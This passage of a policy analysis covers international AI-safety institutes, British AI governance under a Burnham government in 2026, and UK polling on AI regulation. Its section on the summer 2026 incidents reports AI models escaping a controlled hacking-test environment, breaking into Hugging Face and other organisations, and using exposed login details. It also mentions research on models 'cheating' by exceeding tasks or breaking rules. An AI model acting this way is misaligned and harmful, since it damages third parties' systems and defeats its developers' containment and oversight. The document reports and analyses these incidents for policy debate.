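The same countries stayed in the network, and it kept working. It met in Seoul in 2026 and published guidance on how to evaluate AI systems, according to *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement*, a post by Britain's AISI. Finlay (2026), in *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few*, called the network one of the most tangible policy innovations to come out of the summits. But the network's declared purpose narrowed to measurement, whereas in 2024 the institutes had also wanted to suggest ways of reducing risks. A network devoted to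 measurement can report that a model is dangerous without recommending what to do about it.

### Why the parties converged

Weak growth and tight budgets made AI investment attractive to almost any European government. Germany's economy shrank in both 2023 and 2024, and in Britain, Labour had promised to make growth its first mission but had little public money to spend on it. This does not explain policy in the United States, where the economy grew faster than any other in the G7 in 2024 but the government went furthest in rejecting safety rules.

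Competition for data centres and other AI investment helps explain why parties of left and right converged on growth. At the 2025 Paris summit, Macron advertised France's nuclear power as a source of electricity for AI, and Ursula von der Leyen, the European Commission president, announced a plan to raise €200 billion, most of it private. A year later, the New Delhi summit brought India pledges of about $200 billion (Nolan, 2026, *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*). Rules on frontier AI would bind some of the same companies that governments hope will build these facilities, so a government of any party may fear that acting alone would lose investment to neighbouring countries. That fear is hard to assess because companies might have made the announced investments anyway.

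The Draghi report gave European politicians a respectable argument for loosening rules. In September 2024 Mario Draghi, a former Italian prime minister and president of the European Central Bank, told the EU that it was falling behind economically and needed up to €800 billion of extra investment a year. He also criticised EU rules for technology companies, including the AI Act's use of a computation threshold for general-purpose models. The EU later postponed the duties for high-risk uses of AI but kept the computation threshold. The report seems to have influenced the political mood in Europe more than the rules on frontier models, and it had no obvious effect in Canada or Australia.

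American pressure probably sped up a change that had begun without it. British ministers reportedly delayed their AI bill in early 2025 to align with the Trump administration. However, France had renamed its summit before Trump's election, and Canada's bill was already stuck in committee.

Companies lobbied against AI rules in several countries, and some of their representatives welcomed the change. Richards (2025), of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, called Vance's speech a "much-needed paradigm shift" away from treating AI as inherently a safety issue. This shows what business wanted, but not that its lobbying caused the change, since companies had lobbied just as hard against the EU's rules in 2023 and largely lost.

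Waiting also did governments little immediate harm, since no frontier model had yet caused a disaster that voters could see. In his commentary after Paris, Ó hÉigeartaigh predicted that a major incident could make AI risks more prominent. The incidents of summer 2026 support his prediction so far, because governments in Germany, France and Australia then asked for more control over developers. But no disaster had preceded the 2023 Bletchley summit either. The attention that followed ChatGPT's release had been enough to bring governments together, and by 2025 it was fading.

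Competition for investment is probably the strongest of these explanations, because it affected left-led and right-led governments in the same way and began before Trump returned to office. It doesn't explain why governments kept funding safety institutes.

### Demotion or a change of vocabulary

One interpretation is that governments made safety a lower priority and their main rivals let them. In Seoul, ministers had promised work on thresholds and accepted a role in creating frameworks to manage severe risks. By the New Delhi summit, Labour still had no frontier bill, Canada and Australia had dropped their binding rules, and the United States had ended compulsory reporting. Opposition parties had little reason to attack these decisions because few voters were paying attention and many of the parties had wanted lighter rules themselves. Even Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which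 frontier rules would bind, called the Paris summit a "missed opportunity".

Some people welcomed the shift for reasons unrelated to growth. In *Paris AI Summit misses opportunity for global AI governance*, the Oxford academics Tasioulas, Cofone and Green argued that the earlier summits had focused too much on existential threats and that the Paris declaration better reflected common concerns. They and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce could both welcome less emphasis on "AI safety", but they wanted different policies in its place.

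Alternatively, the word "security" may have let governments continue the same technical work without provoking Washington, which disliked the word "safety". Ó hÉigeartaigh made the best case for this strategy in early 2025. He argued against trying to restore Bletchley's goals at the Indian summit, because a single agenda covering growth, diversity and extreme risk would produce watered-down results. He thought governments should handle the dangers of the most advanced models through separate, specialised channels, which Washington would accept more easily because they would need fewer rules across the economy.

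Peter Kyle, who renamed the British institute, still worried about extreme risks. RUSI's commentary quotes him as saying that losing control of advanced AI "would be catastrophic". Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* describes American policy in mid-2026 as "voluntary, security-focused, adoption-first", which is close to what Ó hÉigeartaigh thought Washington would accept.

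Labour spent more on Britain's AI safety institute than the Conservatives had, the American institute's budget barely changed, Canada kept its institute and Australia founded one. This suggests that governments did not simply demote safety, since their institutes should then have shrunk. But these sums remain very small compared with the investment that governments were seeking, so safety lost ground relative to growth even where its funding rose.

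Britain's institute had an established team by 2026, while the South Korean and Australian institutes still needed more staff. Several governments could therefore claim to have a safety institute long before it could test much.

Published evaluations are the clearest evidence for the security argument, since the American institute kept testing models under Trump, including one jointly with Britain. NIST restarted its consortium's work on chemical and biological security in the same month that it took "safety" out of the group's name. Both countries kept testing models for weapons and cyber-attack risks after they changed their vocabulary, although Britain dropped its work on bias.

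The security argument is weaker on legal powers. Ministers persuaded Washington to keep testing models partly by avoiding any threat of regulation, which left them dependent on companies' consent and American goodwill. If Liam Byrne was right that Washington had delayed British access, that goodwill was already unreliable by July 2026.

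## The UK under Burnham and the return of safety, July to December 2026

AI was not among Andy Burnham's stated priorities when he became prime minister on 20 July 2026. By the end of November he was telling MPs that the world was nearing "a dangerous tipping point". He promised to put AI safety at the top of the agenda in 2027, when Britain chairs the G20. His government also promised more money for testing frontier models, but had not introduced a law requiring companies to submit them.

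### Where the institute went

Burnham said he would concentrate on the cost of living, moving power to the regions and paying for social care. In *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance*, Ball (2026) contrasted this with Keir Starmer's focus on growth, which he expected to depend partly on AI. Burnham later admitted that he had needed persuading to give AI its own minister in cabinet, according to Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), a Greek summary of a Politico analysis.

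Within two days of taking office, Burnham abolished DSIT, the technology department that housed the institute. The government moved the institute to the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the prime minister, along with responsibility for AI strategy and the use of AI in the civil service (Cabinet Office, *Machinery of Government changes*, 2026). A new AI Taskforce at the centre of government would "unlock the opportunities" of AI for growth, prosperity and public services. The government gave no safety reason for moving the institute, which seems to have moved because most AI policy did.

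The business department became responsible for helping companies adopt AI, and the culture department took over the government's AI incubator. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, gained the right to attend cabinet and now works for both the Cabinet Office and the business department. Ball doubted that he would have day-to-day control over work spread across so many places.

Matt Clifford called the reorganisation "a big mistake", Raconteur reported, and Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, also objected to it. A consultant told Ball he did not expect to get any work done with the government before September or October. Others thought the minister's promotion mattered more. Mark Boost, head of the cloud company Civo, said in ITPro's *AI minister secures cabinet seat as DSIT merged with new business department* that direct access to cabinet decisions showed the government understood AI's importance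 to the economy. The institute kept working and tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release in early September.

Burnham kept the institute intact during the reorganisation, when he could easily have cut it or merged it into another body. He had little interest in AI at the time, so this probably shows that the institute had become a normal part of government that nobody saw a reason to attack. But he moved it without a vote in Parliament, and a less friendly prime minister could close it the same way.

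### The incidents of summer 2026

In July OpenAI disclosed that a combination of its models had escaped from a controlled environment the company had built to test their hacking ability, and had then broken into the systems of Hugging Face, the model-sharing platform. According to Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026), OpenAI later found that the models had also used exposed login details on other services.

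This prompted Anthropic to review its own tests. It found that some of its models had reached the internet and broken into the systems of three organisations. Anthropic attributed this to a misunderstanding with the partner that helped run the tests, and said the models had not deliberately tried to escape. Mondaq reports that Meta disclosed similar incidents. The breach of Australia's Medicare portal became public in late September.

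These incidents revealed different dangers. At OpenAI, models got out of an environment that was supposed to contain them. At Anthropic, people had left a connection open by mistake, and the models were capable enough to do damage through it. Better procedures would have prevented Anthropic's incidents, but a model that finds its own way out is a harder problem. The British institute has studied a related behaviour it calls "cheating", in which a model goes beyond its task or breaks rules it has been given. Its research suggests that as models improve, their cheating could become harder to detect and more damaging.

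The institute's testing could not have prevented the break-ins, because they happened during the companies' own tests. The institute usually examines a model shortly before its release. Labour once promised a law requiring companies to submit models before release, but such a law would have the same gap unless it also covered how companies run their experiments.

The break-ins nevertheless changed the politics. On 9 September Ed Davey, the Liberal Democrat leader, raised AI at the weekly Prime Minister's Questions in the House of Commons. The same day Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10%. Jacob Coxon had just resigned from Anthropic, saying the race to build self-improving AI was "gambling with our lives". Burnham told the Commons that AI posed risks to national security but "could be the source of solutions",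 according to LBC's *PM acknowledges AI ‘risks’*.

At the end of November, Burnham said it was "unbelievable" how quickly AI had grown in salience since he took office. Some colleagues who knew the technology better mocked the remark in WhatsApp groups, presumably because they had seen the change coming. The break-ins and the researchers' warnings came within weeks of each other, so their effects are hard to separate. But the break-ins gave politicians something concrete to ask about, whereas warnings of extinction had been public for years without producing much legislation.

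### The American request to withhold models

Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 to approved partners on 1 September without giving it to the institute. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* reported that this was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of pre-release testing. Henry de Zoete, one of the institute's directors, explained in a letter to the Commons Business and Trade Committee that no organisation outside the United States had the model.

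Later that month, Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the institute until American officials had tested them. In Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*, a senior American official defended the request, saying that the companies were American and that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model". A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*, but others in the government played down its effect.

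The report appeared the week Burnham was at the United Nations in New York, where he proposed a leading international role for the institute. He wanted Britain to be an "honest broker" between countries and called for a "single set of global principles and standards". Trump dismissed worldwide regulation of AI as a "globalist scheme". The two governments still cooperated elsewhere, and Diena.lt's *Andy Burnhamas* reported that Burnham announced a partnership with the United States to defend critical infrastructure using AI.

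Narayan said in October that the institute was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the Trump administration had reversed its request, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). Trump's representatives and the two companies did not immediately comment.

Britain may not have recovered everything it had lost. Narayan's example came from Google, whereas the request had concerned OpenAI and Anthropic. The Indian Express reported that he was "very confident" the institute would be able to test the newest models, but that he said a country relying on other people's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

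In July, Narayan had credited Britain's access to the skill of the institute's staff. In September, the staff were just as skilled and both companies still had agreements with the institute, but a request from another government was apparently enough to interrupt access. Voluntary access therefore depends on the company's consent and, for American models, on the US government's.

A British law would have been only a partial remedy. Parliament could require companies to let the institute test a model before selling it in Britain, which would give a reluctant company a strong commercial reason to cooperate. But Anthropic was not offering Mythos 5.1 in Britain, so a law tied to British sales would not have covered that model. A British law also could not have overridden American export controls, which the Trump administration had used against Anthropic's models in June.

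### Sobel's bill and the letter to Burnham

On 8 September, the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill to ban superintelligence, drafted by the pressure group Control AI. The bill defines artificial superintelligence as an AI system able to cause serious damage to national security because it can "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the responsible human authorities. It would also require the government to monitor and restrict "precursors", meaning resources that could contribute materially to such a system, and to work for an international ban.

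Unlike a computation threshold such as the EU's, this definition would not go out of date as training becomes more efficient. But nobody can easily prove that a system meets it until the system has done the damage. Most of the bill's effect would depend on which precursors ministers chose to restrict, and they might disagree widely about that.

In a letter dated 11 September, more than 70 MPs and peers asked Burnham to support the bill and to use the G20 presidency to seek an international agreement. *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reported that they included 15 former ministers and came from Labour, the Conservatives, the Liberal Democrats and the Scottish National Party (SNP), among others. Labour's John McDonnell, the former Conservative minister Zac Goldsmith and the Liberal Democrat peer Floella Benjamin signed the letter. So did Robin Butler,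 a former head of the civil service, and Arlene Foster, a former first minister of Northern Ireland.

The list is politically broad but short, with seventy names, or about one in twenty members of the two Houses. More than 100 parliamentarians had joined Control AI's earlier campaign for binding rules on powerful systems. A ban is a more drastic demand, and it attracted fewer people even after the summer's incidents. Perrigo (2026) reported in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* that similar proposals were under discussion in the United States. The bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would also pause advanced AI development until federal rules were in place, and would set prison sentences of up to 20 years, according to Global News' *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed in U.S. as rogue agent concerns ramp up*. Both sponsors are on the left of American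 politics, whereas Sobel had support from Conservatives.

The government said Sobel's bill was not the right approach. Sobel had introduced it under the Ten Minute Rule, which lets a backbencher propose a new law in a short speech, and few such bills pass. Its second reading was due on Friday 13 November. It is unclear whether MPs reached it, since the House often runs out of time for backbenchers' bills, but it had not become law by early December.

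Other Labour politicians wanted less than a ban. Darren Jones, a former Cabinet Office minister, wrote to Burnham and the heads of the UN and the OECD asking for a treaty on the "regulated and safe development of superintelligence", which he said was "not a ban on innovation or scientific endeavour". Labour politicians held at least three positions that autumn: Sobel's ban, Jones's treaty, and the government's preference for testing and international principles without new duties in British law.

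### The Lords and the human rights committee

Some peers tried to add powers over AI to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which the government supported and which would tighten the security rules for essential services. Their amendments would let a minister order the shutdown of a data centre or an AI system, as a last resort, if it posed a catastrophic risk to critical infrastructure, national security or human life. The press called this a "kill switch".

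The Cabinet Office rejected the idea, telling the BBC that the UK could not "simply turn AI off" because blocking access in Britain would not stop people from developing or misusing systems elsewhere. This is true of models running on servers abroad, but it is a weaker objection to the amendments, which would also have covered data centres and systems inside Britain, where a minister might well need to act quickly. The better argument against them is that ministers can already ask operators to disconnect a dangerous system, and that a badly judged shutdown could interrupt hospitals or power supplies.

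Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights also called for a new AI bill, citing the "scale and seriousness of threats posed to human rights" by AI systems. This concern is wider than frontier safety, so a bill to address it would have to cover issues such as surveillance and discrimination as well as dangerous models. A bill that broad could stall, as Labour's combined plan for frontier safety and copyright had.

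Peers were also frustrated that the "comprehensive" legislation promised under Starmer had never appeared. By mid-September, Burnham had revived neither that promise nor the narrower testing bill that had lapsed before he took office. Mondaq found no movement towards an AI bill under him.

### New money and the institute's letter

The government was more willing to spend money. In October it promised the institute a further £120 million. According to 10 Downing Street, the Budget then put another £500 million into testing frontier AI, using AI for cyber defence, and protecting schools, hospitals and councils. This was in addition to £200 million from the last Spending Review, which sets departments' budgets for several years.

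The £500 million is not all for the institute, and the government did not say how much of it would pay for testing. A large share may go on ordinary cyber security, and the total may already include the £120 million. Even so, it matched the fund the government had launched in April to invest in British AI companies, so spending on protection against AI was no longer trivial beside spending on growth, though computing projects and private data centres still cost far more.

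On 29 November the institute's directors, de Zoete and Burnikell, sent Burnham a letter about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better versions of themselves without human direction. They wrote that it "has come a lot closer in recent months" because companies increasingly use AI to develop their next models. They believed, though they "remain highly uncertain", that AI's capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them.

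The directors had evidence of rapid progress in AI's cyber abilities. The institute had found that the length of cyber tasks AI could complete on its own was doubling every eight months, and by February the doubling time had fallen below five months. The strongest models since then were improving faster still, according to ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*. The directors also judged that current safety techniques had "significant limitations", with "no reliable evidence" that they would be adequate for much more capable systems.

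The cyber measurements are stronger evidence about capability than about control. A model that can complete longer hacking tasks is more dangerous in the wrong hands, but it may not be able to design its successor without help. The claim about self-improvement rests more on the directors' judgement and on what the companies tell them. The institute's closeness to the companies helps here, because outsiders cannot easily see how much of a laboratory's work AI has taken over.

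Burnham asked the institute to publish the letter on 30 November, the day he appeared before the Liaison Committee, made up of the chairs of the Commons select committees. He based his case for action on the letter's conclusions. The Conservatives had created the institute partly to give ministers their own source of advice on frontier AI, and a prime minister from another party was now publicly relying on its advice. But the directors have no legal right to publish advice that a prime minister would prefer to keep private.

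### Burnham's four guardrails

On the same day, Burnham set out four guardrails for an international agreement. 10 Downing Street listed them in general terms, and they differ considerably in what they would require of companies.

| Guardrail | What it would require |
|---|---|
| Control | AI does what people want, and they can notice when it goes wrong and intervene |
| Openness | Developers tell governments and the public about risks, and report incidents quickly |
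| Outside checks | Independent experts can verify that developers are managing the risks |
| Public benefit | AI serves science and medicine, and bad actors cannot get hold of it |

If the institute is right about current safety techniques, no developer yet knows how to guarantee control. Public benefit is too broad to enforce. Openness and outside checks are practical duties, and the EU already imposes versions of both on the most capable models. Parliament could, without waiting for other countries, impose them on companies that sell AI in Britain.

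Burnham instead wants the G20 to agree them as a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety. IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards* (2026) dates the Manchester summit to 27 and 28 November 2027. Burnham accepted that the world could not wait until then to act, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. In the meantime, he offered the institute's expertise to other countries, asked it to publish proposals for technical standards before the G20 met in Miami in December, and created a cabinet committee on AI that he would chair.

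Burnham also connected the guardrails to a cyber-attack in late November on the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays benefits. He said its speed and nature suggested the attackers had used AI tools, although investigators had not established who was responsible. The National Cyber Security Centre had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. Burnham gave no breakdown of these reports, and organisations may have become quicker to suspect AI and report it. The attack on the department was probably a case of people misusing AI, whereas in the summer's break-ins, agents did things their developers had not intended. External checks on models could help with either danger, but better security in government departments would help only with attacks from outside.

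The compact is modelled on Gordon Brown's G20 presidency, when the leaders of the largest economies agreed to strengthen financial regulation after the 2008 crisis. That crisis had already damaged nearly every G20 economy, so the leaders had strong reasons to agree quickly. AI had caused no comparable damage by late 2026, and the two countries with the most advanced models, the United States and China, were competing over them.

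The G20 had also moved in the opposite direction in September, when all its members endorsed the Carolina Principles, non-binding American guidelines for regulating AI lightly, sector by sector, and avoiding new regulatory bodies. Britain was among them, according to Business Standard's *US secures G20 support for light-touch rules on AI, emerging tech*. A compact that relied on existing bodies might be compatible with the principles, but Trump was due to ask G20 leaders to adopt them formally in December, at the summit where Burnham planned to outline his ideas. According to Enikos' summary of Politico, officials did not expect Burnham to make much progress there and planned to begin private talks instead.

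The British government described its aim as a regulatory "coalition of the willing", according to The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026). Such a coalition could start without Washington or Beijing, but it would then leave out the governments with direct power over most frontier developers. The newspaper also reported that King Charles launched the Dumfries House Principles on 4 December with executives from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, Nvidia and other companies. Under the principles, developers and users of AI should share responsibility for foreseeable harms. The principles are voluntary and were not intended to shape regulation.

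### The Norwegian and Finnish initiative

Burnham did not join the most prominent international proposal of the autumn. On 21 September Jonas Gahr Støre, the Norwegian prime minister, and Alexander Stubb, the Finnish president, launched "A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models". Twenty-two leaders endorsed it, including Anthony Albanese of Australia, Mark Carney of Canada and Friedrich Merz of Germany. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) noted that the United States, China, Britain and France were not among the endorsers.

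The leaders asked companies to accept mandatory testing before they deploy a model, with independent evaluators who have enough access to test it properly. They asked governments to develop common standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also asked UN members to consider a new institution that could set standards, help verify that developers follow them, and convene governments when AI systems cross agreed capability thresholds. Støre compared the proposed institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). The call is not binding and does not itself create the institution.

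There are two plausible reasons why Burnham did not sign the call. It demands mandatory testing, which Britain did not have, and it appeared a day before he met Trump, who opposed international control of AI and whose officials could affect the institute's access to American models. Britain had made a similar choice in Paris in 2025, when it joined Washington in declining to sign a declaration that most other countries signed. Burnham may also have wanted to reserve the subject for his own compact. Disagreement about the call's aims does not explain his decision, because his guardrails cover much of the same ground. Nor do the Carolina Principles, because Australia, Canada and Germany had endorsed them and still signed the call.

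On 12 November Narayan and his Norwegian counterpart signed a separate statement of intent, reproduced in the Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence*. Britain's institute and AI Norway, a government centre for responsible AI, plan to share knowledge about testing and the risks of advanced systems. The two governments will also look for ways their initiatives can reinforce each other. According to Xinhua's *Norway, Britain agree to deepen AI cooperation* (2026), the statement is not binding, but the two sides hope to follow it with a more specific memorandum.

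### What is still not law

By early December 2026, after a summer of incidents and an autumn of speeches, Parliament had passed no statute on frontier AI.

| Proposal | Main supporters | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Compulsory testing of the most powerful models | Labour's 2024 manifesto | No bill |
| A legal basis for the institute | Critics of the voluntary system | None |
| A ban on superintelligence | Alex Sobel, Control AI and more than 70 parliamentarians | Government opposed |
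| Power to shut down AI systems or data centres | Members of the House of Lords | Government opposed |
| A general AI bill | Joint Committee on Human Rights | No bill |
| Stronger cyber security rules | The government | Bill still before Parliament |

The cyber security bill is the closest to becoming law, but it regulates possible victims of an attack more than AI developers. It would cover essential services, data centres and IT providers, and require them to report serious attacks within 24 hours. It would not require OpenAI to report that one of its agents had broken into someone else's system. It also would not automatically cover the Department for Work and Pensions, the victim of the November attack, because ministers had promised only to review whether to include government services.

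The government's reasons for avoiding a frontier law had weakened by then. In the summer Narayan had warned that a hasty change could lead Britain to lose access to models, but the institute temporarily lost some of that access even without a law. Some developers were also asking for rules. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published principles for AI legislation in November that included testing, auditing and independent evaluators. Companies that support legislation in general may still object to a particular British bill, and an international agreement would reach further than a national law. But the government could have pursued both, by introducing duties of openness and outside checks at home and using them as a model for the compact.

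### The other parties

By December, journalists were looking for differences between the parties on AI, as in PoliticsHome's *Where Are The Political Dividing Lines Being Drawn On AI?* (2026). The opposition parties other than Reform UK had uneven public positions, and their individual members had often gone further than their leaders.

| Party | The party or its leader | Individual members |
|---|---|---|
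| Conservative | Founded the institute; in 2024 promised freer innovation and leadership in AI safety; current view of a frontier law unclear | Goldsmith and others signed the letter for a ban |
| Liberal Democrat | In 2024 wanted regulation within EU and international frameworks; Davey raised the withheld Anthropic model in the Commons | Charlie Maynard questioned the voluntary system; Benjamin signed the letter |
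| Green | In 2024 wanted regulation within EU and international frameworks; current view of a ban or testing law unclear | Unclear |
| SNP | Unclear | Some signed the letter |

The Liberal Democrats had the most consistent record. Maynard questioned Narayan about the voluntary system in July, and in September Davey took up the first prominent case of a company withholding a model. Both questions implied that the system was too weak, but neither included a detailed proposal for a law.

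The Conservatives were in a more awkward position, because they could claim credit for the institute but had chosen the voluntary system whose limits were now visible. Conservative signatures on the letter do not show what the party's leaders thought, just as Labour signatures did not represent the government. The SNP signatures are weak evidence of that party's position for the same reason.

The critics faulted ministers for relying on voluntary access, failing to legislate or leaving out emergency powers. None of them wanted the institute to do less, so the argument was still about how to achieve a shared goal. Burnham encouraged this by telling the Commons that his invitation to join the discussion was "open to colleagues on all sides of the House". However, the parties had not had to vote on a frontier AI bill, which would impose costs on companies and might affect investment. Until ministers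 introduce one, opposition leaders can complain about the gaps without saying which duties they would impose.

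## What voters of different parties think about regulating AI outside the United States

In British surveys, large majorities on both the left and the right want AI regulated, and the gap between them is only a few percentage points. This agreement is part of the reason British opposition leaders can avoid saying which duties they would impose on AI companies. People disagree more about particular uses of AI, such as facial recognition by the police. The detailed figures are British and may not hold in countries with different parties and laws.

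### Using AI, liking it, fearing it and wanting rules

Surveys often mix four attitudes that need not go together: using AI, liking it, fearing it and wanting the government to regulate it. *AI and the Future of Work* (2026), a survey of 2,000 people conducted in April by the Policy Institute at King's College London, found that 43% expected to use AI in the future, 48% would rather avoid it and 41% were afraid of it. Only 26% disagreed that they would use it, so about a fifth of the public would rather avoid AI but haven't ruled out using it. Some of them probably expect to have little choice at work.

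Widespread use of AI does not reliably reduce fear of it. UK Compass' *What the UK public thinks about AI*, a report by the research firm Diffusion, sorts the public into six groups by attitude. In three of these groups, more than 80% of people have used AI, but the shares who are more concerned than excited about it are 27%, 46% and 81%.

Party differences on AI can point in different directions depending on the question. A 2026 Freshwater Strategy poll, reported in City AM's *Labour voters lead AI adoption as public remains split on impact*, found that Labour supporters were more likely to use AI assistants than voters of any other major party. But the main academic study of the subject found that people with right-wing views were more positive about AI than those with left-wing views.

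These findings are compatible, because Labour's lead may have more to do with who its supporters are than with what they believe. In the same poll, 82% of people under 35 had used AI assistants, compared with 66% of all voters. Diffusion found that ethnic minority respondents were more likely than white British respondents to have used AI and to support Labour. Party support also differs from ideology, since many people with left-wing economic views vote for other parties.

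People's feelings about AI don't necessarily predict their views on regulating it. Someone who enjoys using AI may want strict rules for the same reason that frequent flyers want strict aircraft inspections. Someone who fears AI may see little point in new laws if they think the government can't enforce them.

### The British Social Attitudes study

The study that found the right more positive appeared in *BSA 42*, the 42nd British Social Attitudes report (Sippy, Margetts and colleagues, 2025). It used a survey of 3,513 UK adults that the National Centre for Social Research (NatCen) carried out in November 2024. NatCen's panel is probability-based, meaning researchers select people at random instead of letting them volunteer (NatCen, *How does the public feel about Artificial Intelligence (AI)?*). That makes the sample more trustworthy than those of most opinion polls.

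The researchers placed people on two scales, left to right and libertarian to authoritarian. They compared the third of respondents at each end of each scale, about 1,080 people per group. They did not compare voters by party, so a Reform UK voter with left-wing economic views could be in the left-wing group.

Respondents rated how beneficial and how worrying they found each of eight uses of AI. The researchers subtracted the concern score from the benefit score, so results can range from -3 to +3. A positive number means that benefits outweigh concerns.

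| Use of AI | Left | Right | Libertarian | Authoritarian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assessing cancer risk | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Facial recognition in policing | 0.8 | 1.5 | 0.7 | 1.6 |
| Large language models | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Assessing loan risk | -0.1 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.3 |
| Robotic care assistants | -0.1 | 0.0 | 0.1 | -0.2 |
| Deciding welfare eligibility | -0.6 | 0.2 | -0.5 | 0.2 |
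| Mental health chatbots | -0.7 | -0.4 | -0.6 | -0.5 |
| Driverless cars | -0.7 | -0.7 | -0.4 | -0.9 |

The right scored higher on seven of the eight uses, but the gap varies widely. It is largest for welfare decisions and policing, where people already disagree about how the state should treat claimants and suspects, and close to zero for cancer scans. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, are the closest item on the list to frontier AI, and the gap there is only 0.1.

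The left-wing group was also more likely to worry about specific risks. On facial recognition, 24% of the left-wing group worried about discrimination and 63% about false accusations, compared with 9% and 45% of the right-wing group. On large language models, 48% of the left and 37% of the right worried about job losses.

Left-wing and right-wing voters disagree far more about discrimination by AI than about AI regulation. When Labour removed bias from the UK institute's remit, it dropped a subject that left-wing voters cared about more than right-wing voters did. This probably lost it few votes, since hardly anyone follows the institute's work.

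### Support for regulation on the left and right

Respondents answered the question "What would make you more comfortable with AI technologies being used?" by choosing any number of items from a list of eight. Overall, 72% chose laws and regulations that prohibit certain uses of AI and guide the rest, up from 62% in the previous survey two years earlier.

Because the gaps between groups are small, the last column gives each gap's approximate margin of error, the amount by which chance alone could easily shift it. These margins assume a simple random sample, so the true ones are probably somewhat wider.

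| Groups and answer | First group | Second group | Gap in points | Approximate margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left and right: laws and regulations | 76% | 70% | 6 | 3.7 |
| Left and right: approval by a government regulator | 58% | 55% | 3 | 4.2 |
| Libertarian and authoritarian: laws and regulations | 77% | 67% | 10 | 3.8 |
| Libertarian and authoritarian: approval by a government regulator | 58% | 54% | 4 | 4.2 |

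The left-right gap on laws is probably real, but it is slightly smaller than the nine-point gap between Democrats and Republicans in Gallup's 2025 American survey, which asked a different question. The gap on regulator approval is within the margin of error, though Sippy and colleagues found a small left-right difference after allowing for income, education, age, ethnicity and digital skills. People on the right may be richer on average, and richer people chose regulator approval more often, which would hide part of the difference in the raw figures.

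The libertarian-authoritarian gap on laws is larger. Libertarians chose laws more often, which is surprising because they might be expected to want less state control. They may have been thinking of laws that restrain the police and welfare offices, since the survey had asked about both and this question covered AI in general.

Income and digital skills predicted support for regulation better than ideology did. The study estimated that people with basic digital skills had about 1.7 times the odds of choosing laws, as did people with higher household incomes. Each point to the right on the ideology scale lowered the odds by about 11%. People with higher incomes or basic digital skills were also more positive about most uses of AI, so positive views of AI and support for regulating it often went together.

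However, the question measured comfort with AI rather than political demand for regulation. Someone who wants nothing to do with AI might tick no items because no law would make them comfortable. Someone else might tick the item on laws without wanting their party to spend time passing one. The question also did not mention frontier models, safety testing or any cost to growth, which are the points on which parties would have to choose.

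Majorities still support regulation when survey questions mention a drawback. ITPro's *British public deeply fearful of AI* reports that in the King's College survey two-thirds of the public wanted AI companies closely regulated even if this slowed development. When Diffusion asked people to choose between trusting leading AI companies to manage safety voluntarily and giving the government powers to investigate, audit and halt risky systems, 78% chose government powers and 10% chose trusting the companies. Voluntary testing, the policy of both Conservative and Labour governments, is closer to the less popular option.

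### What polls by party add

Polls that report results by party suggest that voters differ more in how much they trust institutions than in how much they want protection. More in Common's *Britons' attitudes towards technology* found that Labour voters had more trust across the board in institutions to introduce new technology. Reform UK supporters trusted every institution less than other voters did, especially the communications regulator Ofcom, universities and the EU. Most people, particularly Conservative and Reform voters, thought technology was changing too fast. Voters of all parties put protecting children from harm first.

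More in Common also divides the public into seven groups by their values, and one party can draw support from groups that disagree about technology. "Traditional Conservatives", who now lean towards Reform, are the group most willing to trust large companies with new technology. "Dissenting Disruptors", the core of Reform's support, distrust companies, public services and the government, and tend to favour preventing harm even if that slows progress. A law on AI companies could therefore please some Reform supporters and annoy others. On the left, "Progressive Activists", who are nearly as likely to vote Green as Labour, are confident with technology but distrust how government and big business use it.

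More in Common gives no percentages by party in this analysis, and neither does City AM for its finding about Labour, so readers can't tell whether the differences exceed the margin of error.

UK Compass gives figures by voting intention. Diffusion asked people whether they preferred to "rein in the unchecked power of billionaires" or to support business and engineers to drive growth. In a separate experiment, it randomly split respondents into three groups and asked how important it was for the UK to develop its own AI. One group got a neutral question, another was asked about doing so instead of relying on American technology, and the third was asked about doing so before China does.

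| Voting intention | Rein in billionaires | Own AI important: neutral question | Instead of relying on the US | Before China does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 90% | 37% | 57% | 34% |
| Labour | 62% | 65% | 71% | 69% |
| Reform UK | 55% | 53% | 57% | 69% |
| Conservative | 47% | 56% | 69% | 63% |

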